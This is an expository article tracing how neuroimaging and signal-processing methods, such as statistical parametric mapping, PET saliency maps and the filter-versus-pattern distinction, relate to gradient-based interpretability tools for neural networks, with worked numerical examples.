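# How signal processing and neuroimaging shaped neural network interpretability

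## Background on brain imaging, signal processing and network explanation

Neural network interpretability is the study of what a trained model computes and why it gives the outputs it does. An artificial neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are set by training on examples. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that models are hard to understand because people specify how they learn, but not what they learn. Researchers have therefore built tools to examine networks, such as heat maps over an input image and small classifiers applied to a network's internal state. Many of these tools have close counterparts in neuroimaging, which studies the living brain through scans and electrical recordings, and in signal processing, the branch of engineering that extracts wanted signals from noisy measurements.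 Several of the neuroimaging methods predate their counterparts in interpretability.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) argued in *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* that brains and large networks pose a common problem, how distributed parts give rise to complex behaviour, and urged interpretability researchers to adopt neuroscientists' tools. The historical question is how much these researchers had already borrowed from neuroscience, by what route, and which assumptions they had adopted with it.

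### What the instruments measure

Positron emission tomography (PET) follows a radioactive tracer through the body. The participant inhales the tracer or receives it by injection, often as a radioactive form of water or sugar, and detectors around the head pick up the resulting gamma rays. Active brain tissue draws more blood and uses more glucose, so the tracer indirectly shows neural activity. Hahn, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping dynamics in neuronal activation and molecular connectivity with functional PET*, date the first such studies to around 1980. A conventional measurement takes minutes, and the radiation limits how often a person can be scanned. The review *Brain Functional Correlates of Resting Hypnosis and Hypnotizability* lists this limit and cost as drawbacks.

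Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) needs no tracer. Blood's magnetic properties depend on how much oxygen it carries, and active brain tissue receives more oxygenated blood than it uses. The scanner measures that surplus. According to *Making Sense of Real-Time Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging (rtfMRI) and rtfMRI Neurofeedback*, the signal peaks five or six seconds after the activity and in most regions changes by only about 0.5 to 1.5 per cent, which is small compared with the noise. Even so, fMRI was cheaper and simpler than PET, and it made functional brain imaging available to many more laboratories.

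Both techniques produce a three-dimensional image made up of voxels, small boxes of tissue a few millimetres across, each with one number per scan.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical potentials from electrodes on the scalp. It tracks brain activity to the millisecond but is poor at showing where the activity comes from. Lee and Eom (2026), in *From EEG Source Localization to Brain Network Analysis*, describe the scalp recording as a spatially blurred mixture. Activity from one source in the brain reaches many electrodes, so each electrode records a mix of brain sources, along with signals from the heart and the eye muscles.

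### Many measurements and few examples

*Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps* (Mørch, Kjems and colleagues, 1995) used 64 PET scans to predict the rate at which people moved their eyes. The scans came from eight people, who were each scanned once at eight different rates. Each scan had 128 × 128 × 48 voxels, or 786,432. Masking out the inactive ones left 34,863, still far more than the number of scans.

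Suppose the prediction is just a weighted sum of the voxels. There are then 34,863 weights to find and 64 examples to find them from. Take any set of weights *w* that fits, and add to it any vector *u* at right angles to all 64 scans. For every scan *x* in the set,

(*w* + *u*) · *x* = *w* · *x*

so the predictions stay exactly as they were, while the weights, drawn as a picture of the brain, may look completely different. The vectors *u* that can do this fill a space of at least 34,799 dimensions. Mørch and colleagues called the problem "extremely ill-posed". Their remedy was to describe each scan by its position within the space that the 64 scans themselves span, which has at most 64 dimensions and loses nothing about the training data. This makes the fit manageable. It also means that any map of the result depends partly on a choice the analyst made before looking at the brain.

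Two other features of the data add to the difficulty. Signals in neighbouring voxels rise and fall together, so if two voxels carry the same information, a fitting procedure may give all the weight to one and none to the other. Scans of the same head also resemble each other, so 64 scans from eight people can't be treated as 64 independent observations.

### Statistical parametric mapping

The standard analysis of the 1990s avoided most of this by fitting each voxel separately. *SPM* (Ashburner, 2012) recounts how Karl Friston began statistical parametric mapping around 1991 at the Hammersmith Hospital in London. His software tested every voxel, whereas researchers had until then usually outlined or circled a few brain structures and averaged the signal inside them, which reduced hundreds of thousands of measurements to a handful.

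In the 1994 version the software first lined up each person's scans with one another, then warped them to fit a standard brain, then blurred them with a Gaussian kernel typically about 16 millimetres wide. After that it fitted the same small equation, the general linear model, at each voxel *i*:

*x*ᵢ(*n*) = *β*ᵢ₁*g*₁(*n*) + … + *β*ᵢₖ*g*ₖ(*n*) + *e*ᵢ(*n*)

Here *x*ᵢ(*n*) is the voxel's value in scan *n*. The *g* terms are columns the experimenter specifies in advance, for example 1 for scans during the task and 0 for scans at rest, plus nuisance quantities such as overall blood flow. The *β* coefficients come from the fit, and *e* is the residual. The researcher picks a comparison, say task minus rest, and divides its estimated size by its standard error to get a *t* statistic. The image of all the *t* values is the statistical parametric map. Applying a threshold to the map leaves the familiar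 coloured blobs. With 34,863 voxels and a cut-off of *p* = 0.001, about 35 voxels would pass by chance, so the method needed a correction for multiple tests.

Each of these regressions has dozens of scans and only a few coefficients, so the problem is no longer ill-posed. However, the test misses anything visible only in the joint pattern of several voxels. In *SPM*, Zeidman, Ashburner, Friston and colleagues (2025) describe the general linear model and the accompanying error correction as a standard that has hardly changed since its introduction. They also concede that the voxel-by-voxel focus limited what the software could model, and they now make multivariate methods a priority.

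Researchers who trained neural networks on brain scans in the 1990s wanted to produce maps comparable to these. In *Interpretability in intelligent systems*, Lars Kai Hansen, who was on the 1995 team, and Rieger recall that this was a strong aim of network visualisation at the time.

### Encoding and decoding

Statistical parametric mapping predicts brain activity from the task. Prediction can also run in the other direction, from brain activity to the task. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) defines both kinds of model, using *C* for the experimental condition and *X* for the list of measurements. An encoding model describes *P*(*X* | *C*), the brain activity to expect under a given condition. A decoding model describes *P*(*C* | *X*), the probability of each condition given the activity.

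Encoding models can use much more detailed predictors than a task-or-rest column. A typical model in *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology*, a tutorial by Holdgraf, Rieger and colleagues (2017), predicts a brain recording at each moment as a weighted sum of properties of the speech a person is hearing. These properties might be sound frequencies, phonemes or whole words, and the set that best predicts new data suggests what the recorded region responds to.

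*Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) illustrates decoding with a person who looks at a picture of a cat or a dog. A linear decoder multiplies the activity of each voxel in a brain region by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "cat" if the total passes a threshold. The researcher fits the weights on some scans and tests them on others. If the decoder beats chance on the test scans, the region contains information about which picture the person saw.

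That finding is weaker than it sounds. Two particular pictures already produce different patterns on the retina, so a decoder would succeed there too, although the retina is not thought to represent the concept of a dog. To show that a region separates cats from dogs in general, the researcher has to test the decoder on animals that were not used to train it. Even then, success shows only that the information is present in a form that a weighted sum can pick up. Kriegeskorte and Douglas write that decoding reveals "the products, not the process of brain computation".

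Encoding and decoding also involve different tests of whether a voxel matters. In Weichwald and colleagues' account, a voxel matters for encoding if its values change with the condition, and for decoding if leaving it out makes the prediction worse when all the other voxels are still available. A voxel can pass either test and fail the other. When the experimenter controls the stimulus, only the encoding test supports a causal conclusion on its own, namely that the stimulus affected the voxel.

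### Recovering a source from a mixture

Signal processing reaches the same distinction from another starting point. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, write the recorded channels as

*x*(*n*) = *A* *s*(*n*) + *ε*(*n*)

where *s* holds the hidden sources, *ε* is noise, and each column of the matrix *A* gives the strength with which one source shows up in each channel. Such a column is the source's pattern. For EEG the equation is close to literal physics, because currents in the head add up linearly on their way to the scalp.

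A toy case with two electrodes shows how recovery works. Say a brain rhythm *s* reaches the first electrode at strength 2 and the second at strength 1, while an eye movement *d* reaches both at strength 1:

*x*₁ = 2*s* + *d*
*x*₂ = *s* + *d*

Subtracting the second channel from the first leaves only *s*. The weights that do this, (1, −1), are a filter, which extracts the signal. They differ from the source's pattern, (2, 1), which shows how strongly the signal appears in each channel.

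If each electrode also has independent noise of equal variance, the subtraction still removes the eye movement, but the result has twice the noise variance of a single channel. Halving the first channel and ignoring the second would give much less noise but leave half of the eye movement in. Which filter is better depends on how large the eye movements are relative to the noise, so a good filter reflects everything in the recording, including the parts researchers don't want to measure.

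*A* was known in the toy case, but often it is not. The recording alone then cannot determine the sources, because for any invertible matrix *M*, the sources *M*⁻¹*s* mixed by *AM* produce the same data as the sources *s* mixed by *A*. Analysts have to add an assumption about what a source looks like. *Recipes for the linear analysis of EEG* (2005) describes three common ones: that a source is the combination of channels that differs most between two conditions, that it is the combination with the most power, or that the sources are statistically independent of each other. Each assumption leads to a different standard algorithm and, in general, to different sources.

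Haufe and colleagues connect this to encoding and decoding, the terms of the previous section. In both cases, the experimenter supplies *s* as a list of conditions, then estimates the pattern for encoding or the filter for decoding.

### A network, its activations and its gradient

The network that Mørch and colleagues trained on their PET scans is small enough to write out. It is a feedforward network, meaning that numbers pass from input to output without loops. The input is a scan in its reduced form *v*, a short list of numbers *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on. Each hidden unit *a* computes

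*h*ₐ = tanh(*w*ₐ · *v*)

which is a weighted sum squashed into the range between −1 and 1. The output *F* is a second weighted sum, this time of the *h*ₐ, with weights *W*ₐ. The values *h*ₐ are the network's activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training is over. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference between the output and the true rate of eye movement.

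The gradient tells how much the output would change if one input number changed slightly. For this network it is

∂*F*/∂*v*ₖ = Σₐ *W*ₐ (1 − *h*ₐ²) *w*ₐₖ

In a linear model the gradient would be the weights, which are the same for every scan. Here the middle factor depends on the scan. A hidden unit with activation 0 passes small changes on in full, while one at 0.99 shrinks them to about 2 per cent of their size. The gradient therefore describes only one scan and others close to it, and an input that pushed a unit close to its maximum can look unimportant.

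Current language models have many layers and billions of weights, but the terms activation and gradient still mean the same thing. Researchers have better access to these networks than to brains. They can read every activation exactly, run the same input twice and get the same values, run a million more inputs, or overwrite a single activation and observe the result. Methods that neuroscientists designed to cope with noise and scarce scans therefore lose part of their original purpose when applied to networks. Correlated measurements remain a problem, because the units of a network are correlated too.

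### The research groups

Five groups recur in this history. The neuroimaging modellers of the 1990s include Friston and his colleagues in London and Hansen's group at the Technical University of Denmark, which worked with PET researchers in Copenhagen and Minneapolis. Computer vision researchers began to visualise what image networks had learned soon after those networks became successful in the early 2010s. Explainable AI researchers aim to make automated decisions understandable to the people who use or audit them. Hansen and Rieger trace the field back to expert systems such as MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s that could answer "why" and "how" questions about its advice. Language-model analysis developed within computational linguistics, where, according to Barez and colleagues, classifiers that extract grammatical information from a network's activations flourished between 2016 and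 2019. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a network through its internal parts and their causal roles. Their field developed around work on image networks in the online journal *Distill* and then moved to language models, and many of its members are motivated by AI safety.

### What counts as a borrowing

People in these groups often arrived at the same equations, but that alone is little evidence that one group influenced another, because solutions to common problems tend to be found more than once. Ashburner writes that the alignment routines in the 1994 brain imaging software were based on an "independent re-invention" of Gauss–Newton optimisation, a standard technique for least-squares problems. A year later, Mørch and colleagues also used the Gauss–Newton approximation in brain imaging, but they cited *Optimal Brain Damage*, a paper on deleting the least useful weights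 from a neural network. In this documented case, the mathematics passed from neural network research to brain imaging, the opposite of the direction one might expect.

Documenting a borrowing requires a citation, an author who worked in both fields, or an author's own statement about where an idea came from. These links vary in strength. A citation may acknowledge a resemblance that someone noticed after the work was done, and Hansen's recollection of the 1990s dates from more than twenty years later. The wording around a citation can show whether the writer is claiming descent or only resemblance. Barez and colleagues write that sparse autoencoders, a current tool for splitting a network's activations into simpler parts, are "built directly on" earlier work in sparse coding, but that recent studies of circuits in language models "resonate with" older work on recurrent networks. Where no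 link turns up, independent rediscovery is the reasonable default, though a missing citation doesn't prove it, because people also pick up ideas from lectures, colleagues and shared software.

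## Sensitivity maps from brain scans to image classifiers

Mørch and colleagues drew a map from their PET network by adapting a measure that engineers used to shrink networks. *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1990) defined the saliency of a weight as the change in training error caused by deleting it. A weight close to zero can still have a high saliency, because the error may be very sensitive to it.

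### From deleting weights to deleting voxels

Deleting each weight in turn and running the network over all the data again would take far too long. Le Cun and colleagues estimated the result with a Taylor series, which predicts the effect of a change from the slopes and curvatures at the current point. If the weights *u* change by *δu*, the error *E* changes by

*δE* = Σᵢ *g*ᵢ *δu*ᵢ + ½ Σᵢ *h*ᵢᵢ *δu*ᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ *h*ᵢⱼ *δu*ᵢ *δu*ⱼ + higher-order terms

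where *g* stands for the slopes of the error and *h* for its second derivatives. Only the second sum survives their simplifications. After training, the error is at a minimum, so the slopes are zero. They ignored the cross terms, since a network with 2,600 adjustable weights has about 6.5 million of these second derivatives, and they assumed that the higher-order terms were small. Deleting weight *k* means *δu*ₖ = −*u*ₖ, which gives

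*s*ₖ = ½ *h*ₖₖ *u*ₖ²

In a network that read handwritten digits, the predicted rise in error matched the actual rise for up to about 800 deleted weights, or 30 per cent of the total. Beyond that, the two diverged.

Mørch and colleagues applied the same idea to the inputs. They defined a voxel's saliency as the change in training loss when that voxel is removed. The network received each scan as at most 64 numbers, each a weighted sum of voxels, *v*ₖ = Σᵢ *b*ₖᵢ *x*ᵢ, where *b*ₖ is a basis vector. A hidden unit with weight *w*ₐₖ on each *v*ₖ therefore has an effective weight of Σₖ *b*ₖᵢ *w*ₐₖ on voxel *i*. At most 64 adjustable numbers fix the unit's weights on all 34,863 voxels, which the group called massive weight sharing. To remove voxel *i*, they set *b*ₖᵢ to zero in every basis vector. Since they had already subtracted the average scan, this is equivalent to replacing the voxel's value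 with its average over the training set.

Strictly, they should then have retrained the network without the voxel, and repeated this 34,863 times. They argued that with so many correlated voxels the loss of one hardly moves the best weights, and skipped the retraining. A Taylor expansion then removed the need to rerun the network for each voxel. The expansion is easiest to follow in terms of the gradient. Let *e*ⱼ be the target for scan *j* minus the network's output *F*, and let

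*c*ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢⱼ × ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ

be the voxel's value in that scan, measured from its average, times the gradient there. Removing the voxel changes the output by roughly −*c*ᵢⱼ. For a cost of ½ Σⱼ *e*ⱼ², the saliency is then approximately

*δE*ᵢ ≈ Σⱼ *e*ⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ + ½ Σⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ²

The first sum is the first-order term. The second is the second-order term under the Gauss–Newton approximation, which leaves out the network's own curvature. Interpretability researchers later applied this kind of first-order approximation to internal activations and called it attribution patching.

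Le Cun and colleagues could drop their first-order term because the slopes are zero at a minimum. The term also vanishes here if training has fully minimised the cost over weights that can use the whole space of the scans, since Σⱼ *e*ⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ is then zero for every voxel. It matters when the network is not at such a minimum, for instance after pruning, which deletes weights to limit overfitting. Mørch and colleagues note that saliencies can then be negative, because removing a voxel can let a pruned network fit the training scans slightly better. They treated negative values as zero.

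### The PET maps

Besides the eye-movement data, the group tested the method on 64 scans from eight people. Each person lay still for four scans and performed a finger movement task for the other four, and the network classified each scan as rest or task.

For eye movements, the largest cluster of salient voxels lay in the visual cortex at the back of the brain, which agreed with the results of statistical parametric mapping and another established method on the same data. For finger movements, the map highlighted the primary sensorimotor cortex. A neurologist would have predicted both regions. Finding them is a reasonable check on a new method, but it doesn't show that the nonlinear network found anything a voxel-by-voxel test would miss.

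Mørch and colleagues also checked the approximations. At three levels of the brain, they compared the first- and second-order estimates with the actual change in cost when each voxel was removed. The three sets of images were almost identical, and adding the second-order term made no visible difference. They then reduced one slice to nine different resolutions and repeated the procedure. The error of both estimates fell as the number of voxels rose. This makes sense because, when thousands of voxels contribute, each *c*ᵢⱼ is small and its square is smaller still. However, they did not retrain the network for the reference values either, so the comparison supports the Taylor expansion but does not show how much retraining would have mattered.

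### Summary maps without the training cost

Later neuroimaging work used the sensitivity of the classifier's output instead of the training loss. *Visualization of Nonlinear Classification Models in Neuroimaging* (Rasmussen, Schmah and colleagues, 2012) traces this approach to Zurada and colleagues, who in 1994 used sensitivity analysis to reduce the number of inputs to a feedforward network, so the original purpose was again to make a network smaller. Kjems, Hansen and colleagues turned the measure into a brain map in 2002. Kjems and Hansen had both worked on the 1995 paper.

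Their map applies to any classifier that gives a smooth probability *p*(*c* | *x*) for each class *c*. For every scan, they took the gradient of the log probability of the scan's own class and squared it voxel by voxel. They averaged the squares within each class and then across classes:

*s*ᵢ = average of (∂ log *p*(*c* | *x*) / ∂*x*ᵢ)²

A voxel scores highly if small changes in it would, on average, greatly affect the classifier's confidence. The formula no longer includes the size of the prediction error.

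This generality was useful for kernel methods such as the support vector machine, which classify a new scan by comparing it with the training scans. The nonlinear versions have no single weight per voxel to plot on a map. In *Visualization of nonlinear kernel models in neuroimaging by sensitivity maps*, Rasmussen, Madsen and colleagues (2011) produced summary maps for three kinds of kernel classifier, using fMRI data from visual stimulation. They also found that linear models did worse on some groupings of the scans, which was a reason to use nonlinear ones.

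Squaring the gradients hides whether more activity in a voxel counts for or against a class, but without squaring, opposite signs can cancel in the average. Rasmussen and colleagues demonstrated this in 2012 with six people who saw a flickering checkerboard on the left half of a screen, the right half, both halves or neither. The classifier had to separate "left or right" from "both or neither". Each half of the screen mainly activates the visual cortex on the opposite side of the brain. In a "left" scan the right visual cortex is active, and reducing its activity would make the scan look more like "neither". In a "right" scan the same region is quiet, and increasing its activity would make the scan look more like "both". The gradients for that region therefore have opposite signs, although both scans carry the same label.

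To test whether the maps were reproducible, the researchers trained the classifier on three participants, trained it again on the other three and correlated the two maps. Maps of squared gradients had correlations of 0.76 and 0.78, while averages of signed gradients had a correlation of only 0.36. The researchers then grouped the scans by their measurements and gradients together, without using the original four conditions, and averaged within each group. This raised the correlations between signed maps to between 0.53 and 0.61, and the groups matched the four conditions almost perfectly. The overall signed average had correlated poorly because the classifier used the same voxels differently in different scans.

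### Explaining one case at a time

The other way to avoid cancellation is not to average. According to Rasmussen and colleagues, Golland and colleagues did this in 2005 for classifiers of anatomical shape, by examining the classifier near individual examples. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues proposed it as a general method in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009). They objected that existing work on neural networks took only an "ensemble view", in which an input is useful or useless for the dataset as a whole. They explained a single case by the gradient of the class probability at that point. This works for wrong predictions as well as right ones, because it uses the label the model gave rather than the true one.

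Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a compound causes mutations, using counts of 142 molecular substructures. On 4,512 test compounds, nine of the ten substructures that chemists already knew to be harmful had mostly positive gradients. Epoxides, one of these substructures, raised the predicted risk in most compounds that contained them. In steroids, however, the gradient for epoxides was almost always just below zero. Toxicologists had reported in 1983 that steroids are immune to this effect. An average over all compounds would have hidden the exception.

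The method may give no explanation for a case in the very middle of its class, because the gradient is zero where the predicted probability peaks. Baehrens and colleagues suggested using second derivatives there, which can identify a relevant input but not the direction of its effect. This also fails if the probability is completely flat around the case.

Researchers can hardly avoid making a separate sensitivity map for each photograph. An average over brain scans is meaningful because, after alignment, a given voxel refers to roughly the same place in every brain. Lelièvre and Chen (2024) point out in *Integrated Gradient Correlation* that a cat can appear anywhere in a picture, so an average map of the pixels that matter for "cat" would tell a researcher very little.

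Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the individual map to large image classifiers. Their network had learned 1,000 categories from 1.2 million photographs. They began with a linear classifier, whose score for a class is *w* · *I* + *b* for an image *I*. There, the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to one particular image *I*₀ a first-order Taylor expansion gives the score *S* the same form:

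*S*(*I*) ≈ *w* · *I* + *b*, with *w* = ∂*S*/∂*I* at *I*₀

The map shows the absolute values of *w*. A colour pixel has three values, one per colour channel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network, the same operation that computes gradients during training.

Simonyan and colleagues tested the maps by using them to locate objects. After a standard procedure expanded the most salient pixels into an outline, the method failed on 46.4 per cent of test images in a public competition. The winner failed on 29.9 per cent, but it had been trained on object locations, whereas the network behind the maps had not. So the gradients tend to fall on the object. The result is weaker evidence of what the network relies on, because a classifier may also use the background. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and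 Yan (2017) give the example of a butterfly on a leaf, where pixels of the leaf also received credit.

Simonyan and colleagues write that Baehrens and colleagues had applied "a similar technique" before, but they do not say where their own idea came from. They do not cite the PET work. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) credits Simonyan and colleagues with the idea of saliency maps, although Mørch and colleagues had used the same name for a picture of input importance eighteen years before them.

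### The same model under different maps

The 1995 and 2013 maps share a name and a gradient, but they can disagree about which input matters. Consider a model with two voxels and the output

*F* = min(*x*₁, 1) + ½ *x*₂

Increasing the first voxel's value raises the output until that value reaches 1, then has no further effect. Scan A has the values (2, 1) and scan B has (0.5, 1), so the outputs are 1.5 and 1. Suppose that both outputs are exactly right, so the training loss is zero, and that removing a voxel means setting its value to zero.

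| Measure | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in cost over both scans on removal | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| Taylor estimate of that rise | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Squared gradient, averaged over both scans | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Fall in output for scan A on removal | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gradient for scan A | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gradient for scan B | 1 | 0.5 |

Voxel 1 matters more across the dataset. It also matters more in scan A when importance is measured by removal, because removing it lowers the output by 1. But its gradient in scan A is zero, because a small change around its value of 2 doesn't affect the output. A saliency map in the style of Simonyan and colleagues would therefore leave voxel 1 blank, even though it is the most important voxel in that scan by the removal test.

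The Taylor estimate of the 1995 saliency also ranks the voxels in the wrong order, for the same reason. It worked on the PET data because no single voxel had much influence there. In this model, one voxel supplies most of the output, so removing it is too large a change for the estimate to be accurate.

A voxel's effect on the cost can also differ from its effect on the output. If the right answer for scan A were 0.5, removing voxel 1 would correct the output from 1.5 to 0.5 and reduce the cost for that scan from 0.5 to zero. Voxel 1 would then have a negative saliency for that scan by the 1995 definition, although its effect on the output would still be 1. The cost-based measure therefore suits a researcher who wants to know which measurements help prediction, while an output-based measure suits one who wants to know why the model gave a particular answer, right or wrong.

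### Repairs for noise and saturation

Gradient maps of photographs often look speckled, with isolated bright pixels far from any object. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the gradient fluctuates over tiny distances. They moved from one image to another that looked identical to a human, with the classifier's answer correct all the way, and the gradient at a single pixel changed substantially. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image, compute the map, repeat this with fresh noise and average the results:

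smoothed map = (1/*n*) Σ map(*x* + noise)

Smilkov and colleagues judged by eye that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values worked best, and that the map hardly changed beyond about 50 samples. They also looked at 200 random images and found the smoothed maps more coherent, but they had no independent record of which pixels the network used. They concede that scattered pixels might be central to the network's decisions, in which case smoothing would make the map less accurate.

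Averaging over nearby images does little for an input that has saturated, meaning that increasing it further no longer changes the output. In scan A, voxel 1 has the value 2, and its gradient stays at zero unless that value falls below 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 almost never lowers it that far.

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with saturation by collecting gradients over the whole distance from a neutral starting point, or baseline, to the input. Their method, integrated gradients, gives input *i* the attribution

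(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × average of ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ along the straight line from *x*′ to *x*

where *x*′ is the baseline, for example a black image. Take scan A with a baseline of (0, 0). The gradient for voxel 1 is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1. Voxel 2 gets 0.5. The two add up to 1.5, exactly the difference in output between scan A and the baseline. This property, called completeness, holds in general. In practice the average takes between 20 and 300 gradient calculations.

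The choice of baseline can hide features that the network uses. A black pixel always gets an attribution of zero against a black baseline, so the map for a network that correctly recognises a black ball would not show the ball. Brain data have no obvious neutral input, since a resting brain is still active. Lelièvre and Chen therefore average over many baselines drawn at random from the dataset.

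Sundararajan and colleagues defended integrated gradients with axioms because they could not find an experiment that separated a bad map from a bad model. Besides completeness, they required that two networks with identical outputs for every input get identical attributions. They proved that among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only the one that uses a straight line always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that such proofs fix the class of permitted methods in advance. Methods that average over several paths can meet the same axioms and give different answers. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂) with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, which limits the result. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over every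 order of switching the inputs on, splits the credit equally, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either method "somewhat subjective".

Neither repair came from neuroimaging. Sundararajan and colleagues identify integrated gradients with the Aumann–Shapley method, which economists use to divide the cost of a project among its participants.

### Gradient maps return to fMRI

By the late 2010s, neuroimaging researchers were training deep networks on fMRI and using methods from the machine learning literature to make sensitivity maps. These methods were designed for single photographs, and some researchers wanted maps that summarized a whole dataset, as earlier neuroimaging maps had. Lelièvre and Chen compute integrated gradients for every scan, multiply each attribution by how far the true value of the predicted variable for that scan lies above or below the average, and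 rescale so that the totals for all voxels sum to the correlation between predicted and true values. A region's total is then its share of the model's performance.

Lelièvre and Chen tried this on a network that estimated the contrast of a picture from activity in the viewer's visual cortex, with a correlation of 0.56. The first visual area, V1, had a strongly positive share, while the next three had negative ones. They suggest that V2 and V3 correct overestimates from V1, much as an electrode can help a filter by cancelling the signal from an eye movement, and they don't think the model would do better without the three areas. If they are right, a region with a negative share in such a map can be one that the model needs.

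Because anatomy is fixed, researchers can also score maps against measured brain activity instead of judging them by appearance. McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks and Adversarial Robustness*, proposed two tests. The first compares a map with the difference between a person's activity in one task and that person's average over all tasks. The second takes a scan from one task, computes the map for another task on it, and compares that map with the change in activity that would turn the first task's activity into the second's. Both tests score the match by correlation across voxels.

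McClure and colleagues began with artificial "brains" of 32 × 32 pixels, in which they had placed the informative spots themselves. Every model classified the test images perfectly, but the maps differed greatly in quality. When the spots were in the same place for everyone, the best maps on the first test came from a very simple classifier that compares each image with the average image of each class. When the spots moved by up to one pixel from person to person, that classifier's maps were no longer the best.

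The real data came from 965 participants in the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans, and covered seven tasks for the networks to tell apart. McClure and colleagues tried gradients from an ordinary convolutional network, the type used for images, as well as smoothed gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input. The last of these represented a family of methods that earlier randomisation tests had suggested reflect the input more than what the network has learned. They also tried a network with adversarial training, which adds to each training scan a small disturbance chosen to harm the prediction most. The disturbance was about a tenth of a standard deviation per voxel.

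The ordinary network identified 98.39 per cent of the test scans correctly and the adversarially trained one 98.07 per cent, which was not a significant difference. Yet the adversarially trained network's maps were significantly better than those from every other method on both tests. Two networks can agree on every label and still have very different gradients, because accuracy depends only on which task gets the highest probability, while a gradient depends on how that probability changes with small changes to the scan. In one example, the gradient multiplied by the input showed which activity to remove from a language scan to make it look like a movement scan. It did not show that activity should be added around the central sulcus, the groove beside the brain's main movement area, presumably because multiplying by the input suppresses voxels with little activity.

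The scores depend on what McClure and colleagues count as a correct map. For real scans, they estimated it from each participant's own noisy activity maps. That estimate shows where brain activity differs between tasks, which may include more than the network uses. If two regions carried the same information and a network relied on only one, an accurate map of that network would score lower for leaving out the other.

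## Why a classifier's weights do not show where the signal is

A linear classifier's sensitivity map shows its weights, and neuroimaging researchers have often read such maps as showing which brain regions are involved in a task. Haufe and colleagues argued that this reading can be wrong, because a channel can have a large weight without carrying any of the signal, or a small weight despite carrying much of it. They warn that a surgeon who relies on classifier weights to decide where to cut might cut in the wrong place and miss the right one.

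### Forward and backward models

The mixing equation *x* = *As* + *ε* is a forward model, because it describes how hidden signals produce the measurements. Its patterns can be read as maps. A backward model goes from the measurements to an estimate of the signal:

*ŝ* = *w* · *x*

The weights *w* are the filter. Encoding models are forward models, and decoding models are backward models.

Two channels are enough to show the problem:

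*x*₁ = *s* + *d*
*x*₂ = *d*

Here *s* is the signal of interest and *d* is a distractor such as the heartbeat. They are independent, and each has variance 1. The best filter is (1, −1), because *x*₁ − *x*₂ is exactly *s*. The two weights have equal magnitude, but the second channel contains no signal. It is useful only because it measures the distractor, which the classifier can then subtract. By Weichwald and colleagues' definitions, this channel is relevant for decoding but irrelevant for encoding.

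The channel without signal can even get the larger weight. Haufe and colleagues constructed two classes of measurements that differed on average only in the first channel, with noise that was negatively correlated between the two channels. The optimal classifier gave the second channel twice the weight of the first. Its output correlated with the class labels at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone, so including the second channel improved the classification. Similarly, a classifier that compares brain activity before and after a stimulus may put a large weight on the earlier interval, when the brain could not yet have responded.

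Forcing most of the weights to zero does not make the map show where the signal is. In the two-channel case, setting the second weight to zero would put the heartbeat back into the estimate, and setting the first to zero would lose the signal. More generally, the number of nonzero weights does not show how many channels contain the signal, because a few weights can be enough to extract a signal present in many channels, and a filter may use many weights to extract a signal present in only one.

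### From a filter to its pattern

Haufe and colleagues showed how to recover the pattern from any linear filter. Assume that all quantities have an average of zero, and look for the vector *a* that describes how the estimate *ŝ* shows up in the channels:

*x* = *a* *ŝ* + *ε*

The remainder *ε* has to be uncorrelated with *ŝ*, so that *a* accounts for everything in the channels that varies linearly with the estimate. Multiply both sides by *ŝ* and average over the samples. The remainder drops out, which leaves

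Cov(*x*, *ŝ*) = *a* Var(*ŝ*)

Since *ŝ* is *w* · *x*, the left-hand side equals Σ*w*, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. Therefore

*a* = Σ*w* / Var(*ŝ*)

In the two-channel case, the first channel has a variance of 2, the second has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. With the filter (1, −1),

Σ*w* = (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0)

The estimate is *s* itself, with a variance of 1, so the pattern is (1, 0). It correctly shows the signal in the first channel only.

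*Recipes for the linear analysis of EEG* had derived the same formula in 2005 by finding the vector that best predicts the channels from the extracted signal. Under this formula, the weights can serve as a map if the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance, because Σ then only rescales the filter, but brain recordings hardly ever meet that condition.

A classifier fitted by least squares has the filter Σ⁻¹Cov(*x*, *y*), where *y* is the label. Multiplying by Σ cancels the inverse and leaves Cov(*x*, *y*), the covariance of each channel with the label. A researcher could compute this one channel at a time, without training a classifier. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that combining channels improves the prediction, but that the resulting map contains nothing a channel-by-channel analysis would miss. This result is only approximate for logistic regression and for classifiers with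 a penalty on large weights.

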